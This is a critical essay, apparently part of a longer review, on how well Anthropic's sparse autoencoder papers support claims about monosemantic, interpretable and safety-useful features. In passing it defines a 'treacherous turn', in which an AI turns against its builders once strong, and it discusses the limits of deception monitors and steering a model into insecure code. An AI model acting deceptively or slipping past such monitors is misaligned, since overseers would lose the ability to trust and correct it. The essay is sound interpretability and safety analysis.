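The texts displayed for each feature were also selected, which is a further problem. Templeton and colleagues usually show about five texts, which they call representative, from the 20 that activate the feature most strongly. Five texts are weak evidence even about the other 15. If 8 of the 20 were off topic, five drawn at random would all be on topic about 5% of the time, and a person choosing "representative" examples may not choose at random.

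The larger problem is that the top 20 texts may look nothing like the rest. A hypothetical feature might fire on 2,000 texts about sailing and 8,000 about tax law, with activations normally distributed around a mean of 5 for sailing and 3 for tax law, and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The 20 strongest sailing texts, the top 1% of their group, would have activations above about 7.3. A tax text would have to be 4.3 standard deviations above its group's mean to reach that level. The expected number of tax texts that high is about 0.06, so the top 20 would be entirely about sailing around 94% of the time. But 80% of the texts on which the feature fires are about tax law, and five texts drawn at random from all 10,000 would almost certainly include some of them.

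Bricken and colleagues warn that polysemantic neurons can look monosemantic when judged by their strongest activations. They say their own earlier work had concentrated on the strongest examples, so their blinded rating covered the whole range of activations.

The search by Bricken's team for neurons resembling the four features shows how much a top 20 can leave out. They looked for neurons whose 20 most strongly activating texts included Arabic script and found only one, with one text in Arabic, 18 in English and one in Cyrillic. But the Arabic feature has to be built from these neurons, since their activations are the autoencoder's only input, and 27 of them have a coefficient of at least 0.1 in the feature's direction. Similarly, the neuron with the highest coefficient in the DNA feature's direction has no DNA among its top texts. Bricken's team fairly argued from these results that looking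 at neurons would never have revealed the features. The results also mean that someone relying on top examples would have missed almost all of the layer's response to Arabic.

### The illusion in BERT

Even a wider sample of activations can still mislead if all the texts come from the same collection. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an earlier language model, shared a clear pattern within one collection of text but often shared a different one in another collection. A later survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections. A neuron with one consistent meaning would have one pattern, and a neuron that seemed to mean something different in each collection would have four.

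Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to common text datasets, which cover only a small part of the possible English sentences. Sentences from the same dataset tend to be close together in BERT's activation space. The sentences that activate a neuron most strongly can therefore resemble each other because they come from the same part of that space, and a person looking for a shared concept will probably find one.

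This illusion may also affect sparse autoencoder features. Bolukbasi's team found it in linear combinations of activations as well as in single neurons, and a feature's activation is a linear combination with an offset and a cut-off at zero. But the study predates the work on sparse autoencoders and didn't test directions trained to be sparse. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 also leaves less room for an unnoticed second pattern than a neuron that is active half the time. How often the illusion affects features could be tested by comparing the texts that activate the same feature most strongly in several very different collections.

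Templeton and colleagues took their displayed texts from two public collections, Common Crawl and most of the Pile. Neither contains the user-assistant conversations on which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude, and the team warns that the examples may not clearly show features that focus on such conversations. This matters most for features related to deception or to the model's representation of itself, because people study those features to understand how the assistant behaves.

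Images provide a partial check because the autoencoder was trained on text. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fires on pictures of the bridge, which would be unlikely if its apparent meaning came only from a narrow slice of text. But the team picked the displayed images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. They also found that some features fired strongly on many images regardless of content. When they searched for features using a picture of the bridge, the bridge feature came first after they excluded every feature that was active on a picture of Taylor Swift.

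### Names that go further than the texts

The name given to a feature can shape a reader's impression as much as the displayed texts do. The Sonnet paper presents one feature as "Treacherous turns", in a section on deception, power-seeking and manipulation. In AI safety, a treacherous turn is the moment when an AI that behaved well while it was weak starts to act against the people who built it. The displayed texts are about companies that break their promises after a takeover, websites that bring in advertisements once they dominate a market, and prosecutors who go back on their word. The appendix describes the same feature more modestly, as "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event".

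The section on sycophancy has a similar problem. One of its three features responds to people saying "me too". In the texts that activate it most strongly, one character says he is also an orphan, and another says he also has braces. The appendix describes this feature as expressions of empathy but lists it under "Deception and social manipulation". Another of the three responds to sarcastic praise, which is closer to the opposite of sycophancy.

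These features might all be monosemantic, since a broken promise after a takeover and a broken promise by an AI are arguably the same concept. Their names make them look more relevant to the behavior of AI systems, but not more monosemantic. A reader who sees a feature called "Treacherous turns" may imagine that it fires when the model is planning one. Templeton and colleagues try to prevent this misreading near the start of the paper by distinguishing between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying.

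### Prompts, strengths and rankings

Each steering display pairs one prompt with one strength. The strengths range from twice the feature's maximum for an internal conflict feature to 20 times the maximum for one related to hatred and slurs. The researchers don't report, in either the displays or the methods appendix, how many combinations they tried or how many failed.

Trying several prompts and steering strengths and displaying the best result is more misleading when the feature's label is vague. Suppose a researcher tests a feature with a wrong label on five prompts at four strengths, or 20 combinations. If the label is vague enough that 10% of odd outputs would seem to fit it, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, treating the attempts as independent. If the label is so specific that only one odd output in 10,000 would fit, the chance is about 0.2%. Repeated attempts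 are therefore unlikely to explain a model saying that it is the Golden Gate Bridge. A display for "internal conflicts and dilemmas" is much more likely to be a chance match, because a strongly steered model can produce many outputs that look like conflict.

The way researchers rank features also affects what readers see. In one example, Sonnet had to complete a passage in which John says he wants to be alone, and Templeton and colleagues looked for features that made it favor "sad" over "happy". The two features with the largest effect on this choice were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. The feature for wanting to be alone was also the most active, excluding several that fire at the start of any text, but the next two were for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and for the word "alone". Ranking by effect is easy to defend because it is the better way to explain an answer,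 but it makes the model's activity look more abstract than a list of its most active features would.

The Kobe Bryant example also depended on the choice of "Albany" as the wrong answer. With some other comparisons, the method found features broadly related to trivia questions or geography, which might simply steer the model towards naming a city.

### What readers could check

Both papers gave readers a way to avoid some of this selection. The 2023 paper's browser covers 90 dictionaries, has a random sort, and shows examples from across the range of activations. A separate page showed every feature active on each token of 25 texts, which is especially useful because it starts from the text and so includes dull and baffling features too.

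A reader could learn something from the random sort by checking just 20 features. If 15 of them seemed to have a single meaning, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such features in the whole dictionary would run from about 51% to 91%. That range is wide, but it would rule out the possibility that such features are rare, which no number of case studies can do. The reader would still be judging by eye, so the problems with the blinded rating would apply here too.

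In the 2024 paper, clicking on a feature's number opens a larger set of randomly sampled activations. These links help readers judge whether the displayed texts are typical of a feature, but not whether the features themselves are typical, because the links start from features that the paper names. The samples come from equal intervals between zero and the maximum activation, so strong activations are still more common in them than in ordinary text. For reasons of taste, the team also kept the examples for its most hateful features out of the main text, and it didn't link to the examples for one general feature related to harm because they were unpleasant.

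### Reception

In a short note published the day the Sonnet paper came out, Simon Willison wrote that Anthropic had extracted "millions of understandable features". Templeton and colleagues do say that the method produces millions of features, but they inspected or scored only small random samples and never counted how many features a person could understand. Willison stated as a result what the paper had left as an extrapolation. He may well have been right, since two million understandable features would be only about 17% of the live features in the largest dictionary.

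He quoted the list of the three sycophancy features as an example of the paper's "delightful snippets". The list gives their names and numbers, without the texts about orphans and braces. The note also left out all of the paper's caveats, which is understandable for a link with a few lines of comment. One note doesn't establish how newspapers or most readers took the paper, but it does show how easily a feature's name can be repeated without the evidence for it.

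Some specialists were more guarded. Neel Nanda, commenting on the 2023 paper, said only that "a significant fraction" of the features in his replication were interpretable, and mentioned a large group that he couldn't make sense of. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* was more critical and warned about how features get their names.

Golden Gate Claude probably reached people who would never open a feature browser. They could choose their own prompts, but Anthropic had chosen the feature from about 11.7 million. That feature was unusually well suited to a public demonstration because it was harmless, easy to recognize and funny. Users who shared their conversations presumably picked the funniest, as Willison's recipe for a chocolate-covered bridge suggests. People who concluded that Anthropic had found a bridge feature in Claude were right, but the demonstration gave no evidence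 that Claude is made up of millions of equally tidy parts, which would have been a natural next inference.

Neither paper measured what its readers concluded, so whether many people took that step can only be inferred. Researchers could test this fairly easily by showing one group the displayed texts for a set of features and another group random activating texts for the same features, then asking both groups how many meanings each feature has and which new passages will activate it. If the first group were more confident but predicted less well, the difference would measure how much the displays mislead.

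## Which claims went beyond the evidence?

Several general descriptions of these features, in the papers and in Anthropic's announcements, went beyond what the experiments could support. Most started as careful statements but lost a qualification, such as "than neurons" or "we hope".

| Claim | Who made it | Main evidence | Strongest claim the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders "could recover monosemantic features" from a one-layer model | Templeton and colleagues, opening sentence | A blinded rating and four detailed case studies | Features are more monosemantic than neurons, and a few respond almost only to one concept when strongly active |
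| Features are "largely universal between different models" | Anthropic, announcing the 2023 paper | Two one-layer models trained on the same text | Many features recur in a model that differs only in its random seed |
| Steering is "compelling evidence" for the interpretations | Templeton and colleagues | Chosen features, prompts and strengths | For those features, the label predicts the main effect of strong steering |
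| Anthropic has "identified how millions of concepts are represented" in Claude | Anthropic, May 2024 | Dictionaries with millions of features, and tests on about 100 random ones | One layer contains millions of directions that are, on average, easier to explain than neurons |
| The techniques "can provide a kind of 'test set for safety'" | Anthropic, May 2024 | Features related to harm exist and change the output when clamped | Some features are worth testing as safety tools |

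### From "more monosemantic" to "monosemantic"

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues described their features as "a more monosemantic unit of analysis" than neurons, and said they didn't believe the features were completely monosemantic. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues, many of whom had worked on the 2023 paper, opened by claiming that it had recovered "monosemantic features", and left out both the comparison with neurons and the reservation. The titles changed in a similar way, from *Towards Monosemanticity*, which names a goal, to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which implies that some monosemanticity has already been achieved.

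The opening sentence is defensible if it means only that the method found *some* monosemantic features. The Arabic feature comes close to being monosemantic, since 98% of the tokens that activate it strongly are in Arabic script. But this falls to 81% for all the tokens that activate it, and the feature was one of four chosen because they were easy to check. A reader who doesn't know the 2023 paper would probably think the sentence describes what sparse autoencoders generally produce.

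Later researchers repeated the claim in roughly that form. Leask and colleagues criticize sparse autoencoders in their 2025 paper, but in its review of earlier work they still write that the method has been "demonstrated to recover sparse, monosemantic, and interpretable features", and they cite both Anthropic papers.

Templeton and colleagues were more careful about Claude 3 Sonnet itself and mostly called its features "interpretable". After their first four examples, they left stronger claims, "such as most features being interpretable", to a later section that compares random features with random neurons. That comparison can't support a claim about most features, because they set no absolute standard for counting how many features are interpretable.

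### What Anthropic told the public

Anthropic announced in October 2023 that it had found more than 4,000 features that "separately represent" things like DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The detailed tests support this only approximately, and only for a handful of features. For example, the main Hebrew feature also fires weakly on other scripts, and another feature covers parts of Hebrew letters.

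The claim that features are "largely universal between different models" went beyond the evidence. The two models compared had the same architecture and training text and differed only in their random seeds, which few readers of the announcement would have guessed. Bricken and colleagues called this "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for". They also argued for a deeper kind of universality, but they hadn't measured how often their features matched those in other researchers' models.

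Anthropic also said it felt, for the first time, that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science". Bricken and colleagues expected much of the remaining work to be engineering, but they also described themselves as "wandering in the dark" to some extent. This was because they had no systematic way to tell whether they were extracting good features, which is a scientific problem that a larger autoencoder doesn't solve.

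Scaling up also led Templeton and colleagues to emphasize other scientific problems. They list several "deeply fundamental challenges", including what they call cross-layer superposition, in which a model may spread one feature over several layers. They worked on the residual stream partly because it adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, which should bring together a feature that those layers share. But it can't include what later layers will add, and the team considers features that extend into those layers impossible to interpret properly from the middle of the model.

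In May 2024, Anthropic announced that it had "identified how millions of concepts are represented" inside Claude Sonnet. This counts every feature as a concept, but the largest dictionary has eleven features for San Francisco alone, and nobody has examined most of the other features. In its post about Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic also described features as "millions of concepts" that activate on relevant text or images. If a feature is a concept by definition, no experiment could test whether features are monosemantic.

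Anthropic also wrote that features combine to make every internal state of the model, just as the words in a dictionary combine to make every sentence. But the features were only guaranteed to account for 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could be missing, whereas words make up the whole of a sentence. The analogy also suggests that the model has a fixed vocabulary for researchers to read. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* gives the same impression by claiming that the technique lets researchers "decipher the features that are represented inside a model".

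The May announcement did include caveats. Anthropic called its result a "rough conceptual map" of the model's states halfway through its computation. It said that the features were a small subset of the concepts the model had learned, and that having them doesn't explain how the model uses them. Some of this caution carried over into press coverage. The headline of Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) refers to a whole brain, but the first sentence says that researchers mapped "portions" of the model's "mind".

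When Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, it said it was more confident that it was beginning to understand how language models really work. It later wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". The two statements are compatible, but someone who had read only the first could easily overestimate the progress.

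### "Compelling" and "faithful"

Templeton and colleagues called their steering results "compelling evidence" that their interpretations match how the model uses its features. In the announcement, Anthropic drew a broader conclusion from the same kind of result. It said the features were "likely to be a faithful part" of how the model represents the world and uses those representations, because changing the features changed behavior in corresponding ways.

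This broader conclusion is about how the model works in ordinary use, so steering a feature far beyond its natural range is weak evidence for it. The ablations in the Kobe Bryant example are better evidence, but they cover few features.

Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they might be wrong if features split in a messy way that created illusions, or if the effects of features differed from what their activating text would suggest. They wrote that they had "not seen evidence of either", but Anthropic reported evidence of both within months. In July, their colleagues at Anthropic found that three of the showcase features usually didn't fire on relevant text, apparently in part because of feature splitting. In October, Anthropic reported "a disconnect between feature activation context and resulting behavior" after steering 29 features.

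In its October study, Anthropic also described the May results more modestly, calling the experiments "qualitative" and saying they had led it to "hypothesize" that steering might be a promising way to change a model's output. That description seems about right for selected examples. For stronger evidence about the labels, researchers could steer with randomly chosen features at a strength fixed in advance, then ask people to match each output to one of ten labels. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time, and people's success rate would measure how well the labels predict the effects of steering.

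The original text by Templeton and colleagues had no abstract. A version from May 2026 has one, in which they acknowledge that "we lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations". The announcement had called the features "likely" to be faithful. People can make that judgment without a rigorous test, but the public heard it in 2024 without learning that no such test existed.

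This was only a partial change of position. The paper's limitations section already explains, under "Inability to Evaluate", that nobody knows what the correct objective is. The new abstract makes a similar admission, where far more people will read it, and uses "interpretable" but never "monosemantic". But the body of the 2026 version still opens with the claim about monosemantic features and calls the steering results compelling.

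### The 70% figure

None of the main studies measured what share of features are monosemantic. But Bronsdon writes in *A Review of Towards Monosemanticity* that human raters found that 70% of the features in Anthropic's 2023 study "cleanly mapped to single concepts". The review appeared on the blog of Galileo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI systems.

Bricken and colleagues give no such percentage in their account of the human rating. They report median scores and a subjective threshold, and their rubric couldn't have produced the 70% figure directly, because it has no item for the number of concepts. Bronsdon doesn't say where in Anthropic's work he found the number, and he gets much of the experiment wrong:

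| | Bronsdon's description | The 2023 work |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | A one-layer model built for the purpose |
| Activations | The residual stream | A layer of 512 neurons |
| Features | Nearly 15,000 | 4,096 in the main dictionary |
| Human raters | Several, with high agreement | One |
| Typical similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder directions | Above 0.86 | 0.5 in Neel Nanda's replication |

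The description is also inconsistent. Bronsdon says the autoencoder expanded 512 dimensions by a factor of 16, which gives 8,192 features, so it couldn't have produced 15,000. His examples of features, including Arabic script, DNA and base64, match the 2023 paper. He may have combined details from several sources, but the 70% figure isn't evidence about features without an experiment behind it.

Even if that rating had found 70%, the figure would have been imprecise, because the rating covered 162 features and neurons together. If half were features, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 80%. Bronsdon also describes the 70% as "genuinely interpretable", which is a lower standard than having a single meaning.

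### Are features the model's basic units?

Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description after the fact. They took no position, but conjectured that a large enough dictionary would recover an ideal set of "true features". They also allowed that some features might be continuous families rather than single directions, in which case there might be no correct number of features to find. Templeton and colleagues said they didn't know how many features Sonnet has, or whether that was "even the right frame".

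Leask and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit can be divided into smaller ones. They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and also used two published autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B.

One test of completeness adds features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures the effect on the reconstruction. Suppose a concept is present at strength 1. If the smaller dictionary has no feature for it, the squared error is 1, and adding the right feature reduces the error to 0. If the smaller dictionary already has that feature, the error starts at 0, and adding a copy raises it to 1 because the reconstruction now contains the concept twice. An improvement therefore means that the larger dictionary has information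 the smaller one lacks.

In GPT-2, adding features from the larger dictionary to the smaller one tended to improve the reconstruction if their directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller one. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete. This alone doesn't contradict Anthropic's researchers, who never claimed to have found every feature, and it is what one would expect if larger dictionaries get closer to the true set.

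The results on atomicity are a greater problem for the conjecture. Leask and colleagues found that some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in a smaller one. In their example of three colors and three shapes, a small dictionary can have six features, one for each color and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, and use only one at a time. The sparsity penalty favors the nine combinations, although they contain no new information. Making a dictionary larger may therefore move its features away from the basic units.

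Leask's team then trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, which often broke them into understandable parts. For example, a feature for Einstein split into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The parts were similar to features from smaller dictionaries.

This result is good evidence that a feature's direction needn't be a basic unit, but it doesn't show that the feature is polysemantic. A feature that fires only when Einstein comes up responds to one concept, even if that concept has parts. The result matters more for what the feature adds to the model's activations than for what makes it fire. If the Einstein direction includes some of "Germany", activating the feature may affect more than its label suggests. Similarly, the feature for the word "short" also carried the information that the word starts with S.

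The second autoencoder also has a sparsity penalty, so its parts may be no more basic than the features it divides. And some combinations may be real units for the model. Bricken and colleagues considered this possibility because their dictionaries had separate features for "the" in physics, in mathematics and in many other contexts. If their one-layer model represented "the" and "physics" separately, their effects on the next token's score would add up, so "the" would raise the score of "Lagrangian" by the same amount in a physics paper as in a cookbook. A feature for "the" in physics can raise it more in the physics paper, which gives better predictions. They suspected that the model really did this to some extent, but allowed that the sparsity penalty might be creating some of the combinations.

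Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They conclude that training larger autoencoders is unlikely to find them, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using the one that suits the task. That is sensible if features are a tool for analysis, but a list of a model's basic parts shouldn't depend on the task. Many features also change when an autoencoder is retrained with a new seed, which is evidence against a unique set of features. These experiments used much smaller models than Claude 3 Sonnet, but the 2024 paper gives no reason to expect a different answer there.

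### Are features useful for safety?

Templeton and colleagues wrote that their work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety", only that many seem plausibly useful. They had shown that features related to harm exist and can change what the model does. For example, when they clamped a feature that fires on security vulnerabilities to five times its maximum, Sonnet wrote a C program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, causing a buffer overflow, and never released the memory.

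Steering connects the feature to insecure code quite convincingly. But using the feature to catch insecure code would require knowing how many real vulnerabilities activate it and how often it fires on safe programs, and steering doesn't measure either.

Anthropic made a stronger claim about a "test set for safety" in its announcement than Templeton and colleagues made in the paper. Templeton and colleagues described it as "one hope for interpretability" that researchers might one day use such a test set to check whether a model that seems safe in training will be safe in use. They said that this would require the analysis to hold for inputs unlike those in training. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that the techniques "can provide" such a test set, though it acknowledged at the end that it still had to show that the features could improve safety.

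Templeton's team saw two encouraging signs. Features learned from text also responded to images, and many features responded both to discussions of a concept and to concrete instances of it. The feature for security vulnerabilities, for example, fires on vulnerable code and on text about vulnerabilities. This makes a monitor less likely to miss an unfamiliar case. But if a feature fires equally when a model explains what deception is and when it deceives someone, it can't be used to tell the two apart, even if it is perfectly monosemantic, with "deception" as its one concept.

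Whether a feature is useful and whether it is monosemantic are different questions, and failure on one is only sometimes evidence about the other. If a deception monitor often flags unrelated text, its feature probably isn't specific to deception, and if it misses deception, the feature's label may be too broad. But if a classifier trained on labelled examples outperforms the feature, that is weak evidence about whether the feature has one meaning. The classifier can use everything in the model's activations, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so it could beat any single feature even if every feature were monosemantic.

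Features can also be useful without being monosemantic. Templeton and colleagues mention a dispute over a model trained to play Othello. Researchers first looked for directions that recorded whether each square held a black or a white piece, and found no simple ones. The model instead recorded whether a piece belonged to the current player or the opponent. A sparse autoencoder makes no assumption about colors, so it might have led them to the right answer sooner. An imperfect feature is good enough for that purpose if it suggests an idea researchers can test another way.

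Anthropic had mixed results when it tested features as a way to control a model. In October 2024, it found that turning up either of two features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, tended to reduce bias scores in all nine categories of its benchmark, though the neutrality feature may have slightly lowered accuracy. It also concluded that steering "may not yet be a reliable way" to make targeted changes. These results don't depend on whether each feature has a single meaning.

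Some advice to software developers goes well beyond these results. Bronsdon tells them that features make language models safer and easier to debug, and suggests setting guardrails on particular features. He warns that some features remain ambiguous, but a company that followed this advice would be relying on features without knowing their rates of misses and false alarms.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers mapped connections between features in a newer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to trace some of the steps between a prompt and the model's response. They treated the resulting graphs as partial and as a source of hypotheses, which they then tested by intervening in the model. This use of features depends less on accurate labels, because a feature with a slightly wrong label can still lead to a good hypothesis, and researchers may discover the mistake when they test it.
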